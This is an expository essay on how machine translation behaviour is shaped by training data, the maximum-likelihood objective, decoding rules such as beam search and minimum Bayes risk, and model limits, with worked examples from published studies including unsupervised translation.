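A single network can translate among many languages if the input identifies the target language, usually with a marker placed before the source sentence. The training data determine how well this marker works, even though it looks like an explicit instruction.

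Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, trained a network on 55 million sentence pairs covering 100 languages. Every pair had English on one side, so 9,702 translation directions, such as French to German, had no examples. They tested the network on the directions between Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Russian. A language detector found that only 36% of the outputs were in the requested language, and the average BLEU score was 4.0.

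In one case of off-target translation, the network was asked to translate a French sentence into German and returned the French unchanged. For another French sentence, it produced "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal", which is mostly English with some French left over.

The training data help explain this failure. Every French source sentence came with a marker for English and an English target. A network could do well on those pairs by following the marker, or by translating everything foreign into English regardless of the marker. Quadrupling the number of layers and adding components for each language helped only a little. The score rose to just 5.2, and 48% of outputs were in the right language.

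Additional examples worked much better, even though the network had to produce the source sentence of each one itself. If a training pair has a German target, the network translates that German sentence into a randomly chosen language, such as Dutch, and then trains on translating its own Dutch back into the original German. The target is genuine German even if the Dutch is poor, so the network gets practice in producing German from a language other than English. Zhang and colleagues call this random online back-translation. It raised the share of outputs in the right language from 36% to 86%, and the BLEU score from 4.0 to 10.1.

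The remaining 14% may not all be real failures. When the researchers instead used two separate systems, one into English and one out of it, the detector reported the right language only 85% of the time. Both steps had training examples, so some of the shortfall probably comes from detector errors.

Most of the improvement came within a few thousand training steps, which is very quick for learning thousands of new directions. This suggests that the network already had much of the ability it needed and had lacked examples in which the marker made a difference. The repair lowered scores by about half a BLEU point on the directions with real training data.

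Missing pairs don't always cause this much trouble. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an earlier system whose training data paired Russian, Belarusian and Ukrainian only with English. The system still scored fairly high in all but one direction between Russian and the closely related Belarusian and Ukrainian, and a short period of further training on direct examples raised the scores. It handled four languages, compared with a hundred in Zhang's system.

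### Thirty-two sentence pairs

Large language models are trained on far more general text than task examples, which reverses the usual proportions. Developers first train such a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of general text, and may then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. The model has already learned most of what it knows about languages from the general text, so it has less to learn from the task examples.

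In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the number of sentence pairs used to fine-tune Llama-2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, from 16 to 74,623. Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes began with an acceptable translation but then kept writing. Each training example included an instruction naming the languages, in one of 31 wordings.

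Trained on 32 pairs, three or four for each of ten directions, the model matched or beat three general-purpose chat models of similar size on average across 11 test directions. One of these, English to Croatian, had no training examples. Going from 32 pairs to 1,024 added about 2 points on the 0-to-100 COMET scale, and using the full 74,623 added only another half a point. But translation from English into Chinese and Japanese was worse with 32 training pairs than when the researchers just placed one sample translation in the prompt.

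Three sentences are too few to learn Czech from, so the examples must have selected an ability the model already had. Zhu and colleagues found further support for this when they fine-tuned the model on 1,024 pairs with Icelandic or Hausa, two languages almost absent from its original training text. The model produced words in those languages, but often with a meaning far from the source.

The examples determine which task the model learns, so a biased set can teach it the wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,024 pairs, all from German to English. When it translated into English from each of the other languages tested, it reached at least 98.6% of its score after training on every direction. It did badly from English into other languages, often just repeating the English sentence even though the instruction named the target language.

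The hundred-language network made the same error, but this model is far better at handling languages and was given an instruction in plain English. A set of German-to-English examples fits both "translate into the language named" and "answer in English". Training on German to French avoided most of the problem, and the resulting model lost little when translating from English into Chinese. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend against a training set with English only on the target side.

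The examples can also convey a style of translating. In another experiment, the group replaced the German targets with word-by-word translations and tested the model in the opposite direction. For the German sentence "Das finde ich ehrlich gesagt sehr ärgerlich", the human reference translation is "That really bothers me, I must say". A model trained on clean German targets gave "I find that really annoying", while the model trained on word-by-word targets gave "The find I honestly said very annoying".

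In the faulty examples, only the German was bad. The model had learned to translate literally in general, including from Chinese. Judged by its examples, it was doing the task correctly.

Training on word-by-word Hausa translations did less damage than training on word-by-word German ones. Zhu and colleagues think the model was not proficient enough in Hausa to detect and imitate the fault. If they are right, a model that is more proficient in a language learns the developers' mistakes faster, as well as their intentions. Some of the harm could appear with only 32 training examples.

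Llama-2 dates from 2023, and these experiments tested models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the exact numbers should not be applied to current systems. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) studies the same question by training three model families on 20,000 English–French pairs with varying corruption. It keeps the prompt identical throughout so that only the data can cause differences in performance.

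### Translations that nobody put there on purpose

If 32 pairs only select an ability, the model must have learned that ability earlier. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for its origin in the training text of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. Google had trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens of web pages, conversations, books and code, without deliberately including translation examples.

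The researchers split this text into passages of up to 2,048 tokens and ran a program that labels the language of each token. It found both English and another language in 1.4% of the passages. Most of these were not translations. In a sample of 100 English–French passages, many only cited a foreign name or title, or came from web pages that contained unrelated French and English text. The researchers therefore used a second program to search for sentences in the two languages with nearly the same meaning.

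A search of PaLM's training data found at least one translated pair in 0.34% of the passages, for a total of more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. PaLM's developers had unintentionally included a usable parallel corpus. To check the quality of the pairs, the researchers trained an ordinary French-to-English translator from scratch on 3.3 million of them. It scored 37.3 BLEU, against 38.1 for a translator trained on the same number of pairs from a standard parallel corpus.

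The form of these accidental translations also affected how well prompts worked. Some translations in the training text followed labels such as "French:", "FR:" or "Français:". Briakou and colleagues used each kind of label to prompt PaLM to translate out of English. They had found two-letter codes like "FR:" 506 times with the four most common languages, and for these languages the codes produced output in the right language 90% of the time. They had found no such codes for the 29 rarest languages, where the figure was 3%. Overall, labels with the language's name written in that language produced the right language 97% of the time, compared with 69% for English names. A person who knows the standard codes would understand any of them, but they rarely worked for PaLM where the search had found no examples of their use.

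Retraining PaLM would have been far too expensive, so the researchers trained smaller models with and without the accidental pairs to test whether the pairs caused PaLM's ability to translate. They replaced the passages containing translations, about 0.5% of the training examples, with other bilingual text. In a model with 1 billion parameters, this lowered the score for translating into English from the four most common languages from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU. Removing the remaining bilingual passages as well lowered it by only another 1.2 points.

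In a model with 8 billion parameters, the same removal had a smaller effect, typically lowering scores by 2 to 3 points. Even when its training text was meant to contain only English, that model could translate into English from some languages, all of them written in the Latin alphabet. Some foreign text certainly got past the filters, however. Both models were also trained on the same amount of text, which was probably too little for the larger one. The trend between these two sizes is clear enough, but nobody has run the experiment at PaLM's scale.

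In *Translation in the Wild*, the philosopher Yuri Balashov (2025) doubts that accidental pairs are the whole explanation. He points out that they make up a very small part of the multilingual text, and that other material usually separates a sentence from its translation, which makes the connection harder to learn by predicting the next token. He proposes two kinds of learning. "Local" learning uses translations that occur close together, as in the passages Briakou and colleagues found. "Global" learning uses separate documents about the same things, such as news reports of one event in several languages, which the model never sees side by side.

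The second source would let a model learn to translate without any sentence pairs. Balashov offers this as a working hypothesis. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model are consistent with it, but they could also be explained by the model making better use of the few pairs the filters missed.

There is better evidence for a representation of meaning that several languages share, which Global learning would need. Balashov describes a 2025 experiment in which Dumas and colleagues gave Llama-2 two prompts, one asking it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied part of the model's internal state from the first prompt into the second. When they did this at a middle layer, the model answered "limone", the Italian word for "lemon", instead of the Chinese word. So the model represented the output language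 at least partly separately from the meaning, which would explain how a system can understand a sentence and still answer in English when the user wanted German. The experiment used single words, and whole sentences may work differently.

Balashov also argues that fine-tuning on instructions contributes little to the ability to translate. Early models without such tuning could translate, although erratically. When a user asked GPT-3 to translate a French sentence into English, it continued with another French sentence. This fits the results of Zhu and colleagues. General text supplies the ability to translate and a small number of examples make it dependable, so the task is specified partly by text that people wrote for other reasons. Training data come first in Drexler's list of the places where a task is implicit. A developer can at least inspect the data for a dedicated translation system,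 but the translation examples in PaLM's data went unmeasured until researchers built special tools to find them.

### When the examples settle what the source leaves open

It is easy to notice when a system copies the German or produces the wrong language. But training examples can also settle a question that the source sentence leaves open, which is harder to notice because each output looks acceptable.

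The Turkish sentence "O bir doktor" can mean "He is a doctor" or "She is a doctor", because "o" covers both. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences like this one, and the English side has "he" in 700 of them and "she" in 300. A network that fits the corpus perfectly gives "he" a probability of 70%. If the system always picks the most likely output, it will write "he" for all 1,000 sentences, including the 300 that have "she" in the corpus.

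The system could instead choose at random according to the probabilities, and write "he" about 700 times. That would restore the proportions, but it wouldn't make the individual translations more accurate. Suppose the new texts really do refer to 700 men and 300 women. Always writing "he" gives the wrong pronoun 300 times. Choosing at random gets it wrong for about 210 of the men and 210 of the women, or 420 times in total. A developer who counts errors will prefer the system that always writes "he", although all of its errors are in translations about women.

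If half the doctors in the new texts are women, both methods make about 500 errors, so an overall error rate cannot distinguish them. Always writing "he" gets the pronoun wrong for every woman and no men, while random choice gets it wrong for about 350 women and 150 men.

The output also changes abruptly as the data change. Changing 100 of the 700 "he" examples to "she" would not affect the output, because "he" would still be the likelier word. Changing 201 would leave 499 examples with "he" and 501 with "she", and the system would then write "she" every time. If the sentence gives no other clue and the system always picks the likeliest word, balancing the examples therefore only determines which word is the default.

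A bilingual reader checking any one of these translations would find nothing wrong, because "He is a doctor" is a correct translation of "O bir doktor". The fault is visible only when many translations are read together. People's ability to spot a bad translation by reading it is therefore a weaker reason to trust implicit specification in translation. This makes the translator more like Amazon's résumé tool, whose individual ratings may also have looked reasonable.

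In December 2018 Google Translate began offering both a feminine and a masculine translation for some gender-neutral Turkish sentences. Ordinary sentence pairs give one translation for each source, so a system trained only to reproduce them does not learn to offer two. Google's developers had to decide, separately from the corpus, that the translation should leave gender unspecified when the source does.

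## What the training objective rewards and how an output is chosen

The sentence pairs in a corpus affect a network only through the training objective, and a separate decoding rule then chooses the output sentence. Researchers have produced outputs ranging from good German to an empty string by changing only the decoding rule.

### What maximum likelihood asks for

Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that make the human translations in the corpus as probable as possible:

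$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \; \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the objective from the first section without its minus sign, summed over every pair of source sentence $x$ and human translation $y$ in the corpus $D$. The probabilities $P_\theta$ depend on the network's parameters $\theta$. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the inner sum is the log probability of the whole translation. The last token marks the end of the sentence, so the network also has to learn when to stop. Statisticians call this training method maximum likelihood.

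A network does best on this objective by matching the proportions in its data, as with the Turkish doctors who were "he" in 70% of the examples. The objective therefore rewards accurate prediction of what the corpus's translators would write, and a careless translation in the corpus counts as much as a careful one. The formula also treats serious and trivial errors alike. A network that gives a probability of 0.5 to the "not" in "do not give aspirin" incurs a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the same as for giving 0.5 to a comma.

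A good forecast is still very useful, because most of what human translators write is good. The obvious way to use it is to output the sentence with the highest probability. This would work well for sorting, since a well-trained network would give nearly all its probability to the one correct list. But a sentence has many correct translations, so the network has to divide the probability among them.

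### Searching for the likeliest output

Nobody can check every possible output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Their search method is guaranteed to find the most probable output without checking them all, though it is too slow for practical translation. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Once it is less probable than some complete translation, the search can discard it and all its continuations.

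One experiment used a standard Transformer, the network design that large language models also use, and the 2,169 sentences of a 2015 English–German news test. For 51.8% of the sentences, the model gave the highest probability to the empty string, an end marker with nothing before it.

| Search method | BLEU | Empty outputs | Sentences where it missed the likeliest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 29.3 | 0% | 73.6% |
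| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 0% | 57.7% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 51.8% | 0% |

The only method that always found the network's likeliest output was useless for translation, because that output was often empty. A larger network that the group had tuned for a 2018 competition did better, but its likeliest output was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences. Long sentences were the worst affected, and above 40 tokens the standard network's likeliest output was almost always empty. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors", and they find this dependence highly unsatisfactory.

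To see how this can happen, suppose that a network gives the empty output a probability of 0.01. A good translation has 20 tokens, counting the end marker, and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.75. The probability of the whole translation is

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003,$$

less than a third of the empty output's. With 16 tokens the two would be practically level, and every token after that favours the empty output.

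A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. The undivided values are −4.61 for the empty output and −5.75 for the translation, so the empty output wins. Dividing gives

$$\frac{\log 0.01}{1} \approx -4.61 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20 \log 0.75}{20} \approx -0.29,$$

and now the translation wins easily.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, report how a Chinese-to-English translation model scored two outputs for a headline about a bomb in a Thai tourist area. The empty output had a log-probability of −7.91, and "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people" had −9.60. The empty output was therefore about five times as probable, although random sampling from the network's probabilities would produce it only once in about 2,700 attempts. Dividing log-probability by length gives the 12-token sentence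 a score of −0.80, which ranks it above the empty output.

Stahlberg and Byrne found that length normalisation raised exact search from 27.2 BLEU to 36.4 on the roughly half of their test set where the slower, length-adjusted search finished in time. This closed most of the gap to plain beam search, which scored 37.0, but the adjustment has no basis in probability theory. Developers who use it are adding a requirement that the objective leaves out, roughly that a translation should not be much shorter than its source. Length normalisation does nothing to prevent faults such as copying the source, because a copy is about as long as a translation.

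### Bad training or bad data

Stahlberg and Byrne regard the empty outputs as a massive failure of the network to account for the content of the source. One earlier explanation they list is that a network that assigns probability one token at a time has trouble estimating how much probability it will need for the rest of a long sentence.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained network could have the same problem. The last section showed how 1% of copies in the training data can make a copy the likeliest output. Yoshida and colleagues work out how the fraction of bad data needed for this falls as the number of right answers grows. Suppose some of the training examples have a bad output, chosen at random from a set of ten. If a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one remains the likeliest output until a third of the examples are bad. But a scientific paper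 might have $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. Then the bad fraction has to stay below about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, and no real dataset could be that clean.

Their measurements support this. The likeliest output of their translator was empty for 57.7% of the test sentences. The probability of an empty output fell as the source got longer, as it should, but only moderately, while the probability of any single good translation falls exponentially. They also searched for the likeliest output of each fixed length up to 12 tokens. It was nearly always fluent and relevant when the length was sufficient. If the network had ranked sentences badly in general, removing the empty output should have exposed other bad outputs, but for translation it didn't.

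I would not count the modelling explanation out, though, and neither does the data.

When Stahlberg and Byrne required every output to be at least a quarter as long as its source, many of the most likely outputs were still less than half the source's length. Stray blank lines in the corpus would not explain outputs that are short but not empty.

### Beam search, and why more of it can hurt

Beam search avoids most empty outputs because it considers so few candidates. For example, a network might translate "The green witch arrived" into Spanish with a beam of two. At the first step, using invented probabilities, the network gives 0.50 to "La", 0.30 to "Llegó", 0.02 to the end marker, and the rest to other tokens. The search keeps "La" and "Llegó" and drops everything else, including the end marker that would have produced an empty output.

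The search then tries every token after each of the two candidates and multiplies the probabilities. "La bruja" gets 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, "Llegó la" gets 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and every other pair gets much less. After the third step, "La bruja verde" has 0.36 and "Llegó la bruja" has 0.26. Several verb forms could follow "La bruja verde", and "llegó" gets only half the probability, so that candidate drops to 0.18, below "Llegó la bruja verde" at 0.24. The search stops when its most probable candidate ends with the end marker, and here it returns "Llegó la bruja verde". A search that kept only one candidate could not have returned this translation, because it would have chosen "La" at the first step.

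The search dropped the empty output at the first step. That made no difference here, because 0.24 was higher than the empty output's 0.02. It does matter in a long sentence, because a finished candidate keeps its probability while unfinished ones lose some at every step. An empty output that survives the first step can therefore become the most probable candidate. In the 20-token example, the empty output had a probability of 0.01. Fewer than a hundred other tokens can each have a higher probability at the first step, so a beam of 100 would certainly keep the empty output and eventually return it. Real empty outputs are often much less probable, like the one for the Thai headline, which fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that a beam of 100 still missed the most probable output for 53.6% of their sentences.

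Translation quality drops clearly at very large beam widths, an effect researchers call the beam search curse. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) tested an English–French network on 1,000 news sentences. The network scored 36.4 BLEU with a beam of 5, 36.3 with 10, 32.8 with 100 and 14.7 with 500.

A wider beam can also help. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translator for a variety of Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, that sometimes stopped in the middle of a long word. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 eliminated this error on a set of short test inputs, because the complete word stayed in the beam long enough for its score to overtake the fragment's. Whether a wider beam helps or hurts depends on the network's probabilities, how the scoring treats length, and when the search stops, so developers find a good width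 by trial.

### A hidden preference for even information

If beam search does better than the search it approximates, it must be favouring something other than high probability. Meister and colleagues tried to work out what. They use surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, written $u_t$ for the token at step $t$. For the simplest search, which takes the likeliest token each time, they show that the output is the exact maximum of

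$$\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t} \bigl(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\bigr)^2$$

when $\lambda$ is very large. The second term is a penalty for choosing any token more surprising than the least surprising one available. With $\lambda = 0$ the penalty disappears, and maximising the formula means exact search, empty outputs included. They prove a similar result for beam search, with a penalty on sets of candidates.

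"If Beam Search Is the Answer, What Was the Question?" connects the penalty to a hypothesis in cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over an utterance. Many people find "How big is the family that you cook for?" easier than the same question without "that", because the extra word separates the start of the clause from its content. An empty translation instead puts all its information into one very surprising step and avoids the surprisal of all the others. In the 20-token example, the squared surprisals add up to about 1.7 for the translation and 21.2 for the empty output, so even a small penalty on squared surprisal puts the translation ahead.

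In the experiments, exact search with the first penalty came close to the BLEU score of ordinary beam search. Translations with more even surprisal scored higher. With a beam size of 500, BLEU stayed above 35 when the score was adjusted in various ways, but fell to 14.7 without adjustment.

This is good evidence that beam search adds a preference of its own, but weaker evidence that the preference is for evenness. Ordinary length normalisation was one of the adjustments that kept the score above 35. The penalties that measured evenness most directly, such as the variance of the surprisals, did worst of those the group proposed. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because these penalties don't also penalise high surprisal. An empty translation has only a single token, so its surprisals have no variance and it counts as perfectly even by that measure.

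### The likeliest output as a poor summary

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute the problem to the decoding rule rather than the network, because the most likely output can be unlike what the model usually produces. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is practically certain never to occur, and nearly every real sequence has around 60 heads.

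They trained translation models between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, and sampled 1,000 outputs for each test sentence from the model's probability distribution. The distinct outputs for a sentence together covered, on average, only 7 to 9% of the total probability for German and less than 1% for the other languages, so the model had spread its probability over a huge number of sentences. The empty string appeared among the samples for between 3% and 33% of the inputs, depending on the language pair, and usually just once. On text like the training data, the samples also had roughly the right lengths, whereas beam search outputs were usually too short. The distribution itself was therefore reasonable, and the trouble came from searching for its single most probable output.

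*Making the Most of your Model* agrees that researchers should judge a network by its whole distribution, but asks why the most likely output is so bad and whether search can be made to work. Yoshida and colleagues show that random sampling has its own weakness, since it reproduces the training text's error rate. If one word in ten of that text is misspelled, a randomly sampled 100-word story will have about ten errors, while the most likely story will have none. Eikema and Aziz don't propose random sampling as a way to translate either, and their single samples scored well below beam search.

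### Choosing the candidate that agrees best with the others

Their proposal is minimum Bayes risk decoding, which older translation systems had also used. Suppose that $u(y, h)$ scores an output $h$ against a reference translation $y$. The system has no reference, but it has a forecast of what a translator would write, so it can work out the score that $h$ should expect:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(y,h)] = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, u(y, h)$$

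The rule is to pick the $h$ with the highest expected score. In statistics, risk means expected loss, so maximising an expected score minimises the corresponding risk.

If $u$ is 1 when the two sentences are identical and 0 otherwise, only the $y = h$ term of the sum remains, and it equals $P(h \mid x)$. Choosing the most likely output is therefore the special case in which only an exact match with the reference has any value, which is not how people judge translations.

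The full sum runs over every possible sentence, so in practice the system draws $S$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ from the network and scores each one against all of them:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}\}} \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h)$$

With 30 samples, this takes 900 comparisons per sentence.

The three candidates in a small example are "Llegó la bruja verde", "Ha llegado la bruja verde" (the green witch has arrived) and the empty string. A crude score compares two candidates by dividing twice the number of words they share by the total number of words in both. The first two share three words and have nine in total, so they score 6/9, or 0.67, against each other. The empty string scores 0 against both, and any candidate scores 1 against itself.

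| Candidate | Probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Llegó la bruja verde | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.52 |
| Ha llegado la bruja verde | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.48 |

The empty string is the most likely candidate but ranks last because no other candidate resembles it. The two translations rank higher because they resemble each other. If the empty string had a probability of 0.60, it would be chosen, so the method depends on the network being right most of the time.

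The output chosen by minimum Bayes risk decoding also depends on how similarity between translations is scored. "No llegó la bruja verde" means that the green witch did not arrive, yet it scores 0.89 against "Llegó la bruja verde", higher than the correct paraphrase. Developers have to choose a similarity measure, and they usually choose a quality metric, so the metric's faults can affect which translation is selected.

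Eikema and Aziz chose outputs using 30 samples and METEOR, a metric that compares an output with a reference. On the test texts with Sinhala and Nepali, their method averaged 26.0 and beam search averaged 24.3. With German, their method averaged 34.4 and beam search averaged 37.1. They also graded the outputs with METEOR, which gave their method an advantage, so its loss on German is stronger evidence than its gain on Sinhala and Nepali.

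### Language models as translators

Beam search is still common in translation with large language models. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) notes that quality declines beyond a certain beam width, and that most of the evidence comes from a few languages with plenty of data. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam of 5 consistently gave better translations than random sampling on several systems built from language models, but was much slower.

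The mismatch between probability and quality persists in recent models. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, studied Tower and ALMA, two families of language models specialised for translation. For one 7-billion-parameter Tower model, beam search with a beam of 5 did worse than drawing ten samples and keeping the one that a quality metric rated highest. The model could produce better translations than the search for high probability found. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters improved the translations but hardly changed how well probability tracked human ratings.

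Wu and colleagues then trained the models further to give higher probability to translations that a metric scored higher, using about 2,000 English sentences per translation direction. Afterwards, beam search with the same beam size of 5 did about as well as picking the best of 100 samples. Human raters who compared 200 Chinese translations favoured the retrained model in 106 cases and the original in 32. The fault can therefore be fixed by changing what training rewards, but not by searching harder.

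It is less clear whether empty outputs persist in these systems, because Wu and colleagues did not search exhaustively. The closest evidence comes from Yoshida and colleagues, who ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, using general instructions instead of translation. The most likely response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two versions fine-tuned on full responses. Non-empty responses came mostly from factual questions with a single answer, and the fine-tuned versions tended to fail on open-ended requests, as one would expect if the problem comes from having many good answers. Yoshida and colleagues could not run the search on the largest models of the time.

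### What each part contributes

The training objective supplies most of the system's knowledge of translation. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to outputs as long as the reference, it scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly more than beam search, so among outputs of the right length, higher probability did go with better translation. But the objective only produces a forecast. The output rule, not the forecast, determines whether the system should output anything, how long the output should be, and whether a close paraphrase is nearly as good as an exact match. With the same network, one output rule scored 2.1 BLEU and another scored 30.3.

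Drexler's examples of where the translation task is implicit don't include decoding. The closest example is resource constraints, which led developers to adopt beam search because they could not search every possible output. They thought of beam search as an approximation to finding the most likely output, but its translations were good partly because it often failed to find that output.

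## How limits on model size, context and time shape the task

Like beam search, a limit on the size of a network, the length of its input or the time it has to answer can change which translations a system produces. Such limits usually lower quality, but they can also change which task the system performs. They matter most when developers have no translated sentence pairs, because something else then has to connect the two languages.

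### Translation without paired sentences

In 2017 two research groups trained translation systems on a collection of text in one language and a separate collection in another. In *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017) built their English–French training data from the English side of 15 million sentence pairs and the French side of different pairs, so the network was never given a sentence together with its translation.

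Their method starts with single words. A program gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the words near it in ordinary text. These vectors form similar patterns in different languages, so a second program can fit the French pattern onto the English one and pair the words that land close together. The resulting dictionary was 84% accurate for French and English, and 77% for German and English. Replacing each word with its partner gives a crude first translator.

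Training then combines two exercises, denoising and back-translation. In denoising, the program takes a real French sentence, deletes about one word in ten, moves the others by up to three places, and trains the network to restore the original. It does the same with English sentences. In back-translation, which later repaired the hundred-language network, this network learns to recover a real French sentence from a damaged copy of the current translator's English version. If $C$ is the damage and $M$ is the current translator, the network learns to produce a real sentence $x$ from $C(x)$ in denoising and from $C(M(x))$ in back-translation.

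A third component, the discriminator, is a small network trained to identify the input language from the encoder's output. The encoder is trained to make this impossible, which encourages it to represent French and English in the same way. After each round, the improved network replaces $M$ and produces better back-translations for the next round.

One French caption describes a woman with pink hair, dressed in black, talking to a man. The word-by-word translator began its English version with "a woman at hair roses". After one round of training, the network wrote "a woman at glasses", which was less accurate. After three rounds, it produced "a woman with pink hair dressed in black is talking to a man", although it was never given a correct translation.

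| BLEU score | Captions, English to French | Captions, German to English | News, English to French | News, German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 8.5 | 15.7 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| After one round | 27.5 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| After three rounds | 32.8 | 26.3 | 15.1 | 13.3 |
| Same network trained on sentence pairs | 56.8 | 38.4 | 28.0 | 25.6 |

On news articles, the unpaired text was worth about as much as 100,000 sentence pairs.

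*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2017) used a similar method without a discriminator. Its system scored 15.6 BLEU from French to English and 10.2 from German to English. With denoising alone, the French-to-English score was 7.3, presumably because denoising trains the network on one language at a time and never on translating between them.

Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation*, reported 28.1 BLEU for English and French and 25.2 for German and English, more than 11 points above earlier unsupervised systems. Later work has brought smaller gains. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, trained several models for the same language pair, each with a different extra language, and averaged their predictions to create translations that all the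 models then trained on. Compared with a single model, this raised scores on chrF, a metric that counts shared character sequences, by 1.7 points when translating out of English and 0.67 when translating into it.

Damaging the input was essential. When the 2017 group led by Lample left this step out, the score for English-to-French captions after one round fell from 27.5 to 16.8, because a network that receives an intact sentence can restore it by copying each word. Limiting the information in the input prevented this copying, so the network had to learn how sentences fit together.

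### Many translators fit the same text

Without sentence pairs, developers also lack reference translations for choosing between versions of a system. Lample and colleagues instead translated sentences into the other language and back, then compared the results with the originals. This round-trip score was a good guide to when to stop training, where its correlation with ordinary BLEU was 0.95. It was less reliable for choosing settings, where the correlation was 0.75 and relying on the score sometimes lost one or two BLEU points.

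A translation can be wrong even if translating it back gives the original sentence. For example, a system might turn the French "chat" (cat) into "dog" and "chien" (dog) into "cat", then reverse both swaps when translating back. It would recover every French sentence exactly, and its English would be fluent.

Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, state the problem in general form. Let $h$ map the first domain to the second and $h'$ map it back, and let $\Pi$ be any reversible shuffle of the second domain. Then

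$$(h' \circ \Pi^{-1}) \circ (\Pi \circ h) = h' \circ h,$$

so the shuffled pair passes the round-trip test whenever the original pair does. If $\Pi$ only exchanges items that are about equally common, the outputs also look right as a collection. The two requirements that developers had written down therefore allow a huge number of mappings, yet systems trained on them often found the intended one.

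Galanti and colleagues propose that the intended mapping is roughly the simplest one whose outputs look like real members of the second domain. They measure simplicity by the smallest number of layers a network needs to compute the mapping. In a toy example, the task is to map the points of one line segment to another above it. Infinitely many mappings spread the points evenly along the target, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can compute only two of them, one that keeps the points in order and one that reverses them.

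The idea was developed and tested on images, not text. In one experiment, networks of different depths learned to turn photographs of men into photographs of women without matched examples. A face-recognition network measured how much of the original face remained.

| Layers | Difference from real photographs of women (lower is better) | Similarity to the original face |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 |
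| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| 14 | 0.086 | 0.100 |

A four-layer network failed to turn photographs of men into convincing images of women, while a six-layer network produced fairly convincing women who still resembled the men. Deeper networks made better pictures but largely lost the resemblance, so the task they performed was closer to "show a woman" than "show this person as a woman". Changing the sex of a face inevitably loses some similarity, but that is probably not the whole explanation. When Galanti and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to stay close to the output of a six-layer one, it kept more of the resemblance and still made sharper images.

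In supervised training, extra layers rarely cause this kind of harm, because the paired examples specify the mapping the developers want. Without pairs, the network's size becomes part of the specification, even if the developers chose it for other reasons.

Preferring simplicity doesn't always leave a single answer, as the reversed line segment shows. The researchers mention a real system that mapped pictures of cars to pictures of cars facing the opposite way. Their main proof assumes that a function has essentially one minimal network, which nobody had established for deep networks of this kind.

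Depth is also a doubtful measure for text, because a translation model looks up each word's vector in a table and can swap the entries for "cat" and "dog" without adding layers. The initial fitting of the word vectors probably protects better against such swaps. It often amounts to rotating the whole vocabulary, which can't swap "cat" and "dog" without also disturbing related words such as "kitten" and "puppy".

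### When unpaired text is enough

The content of the text can also rule out a wrong translator. A system that swaps the words for "cat" and "dog" will eventually produce a sentence about a barking cat, which is improbable in English. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022) build a theory on such clues in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They want to know whether people could ever translate sperm whale calls, for which no parallel corpus exists.

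They define the goal by imagining a mermaid who is fluent in both English and whale. A translator makes an error whenever its output differs from hers. Since no mermaid is available, training chooses the translator $\theta$ from a fixed family whose outputs are the most plausible English overall:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f_\theta(x_i))}$$

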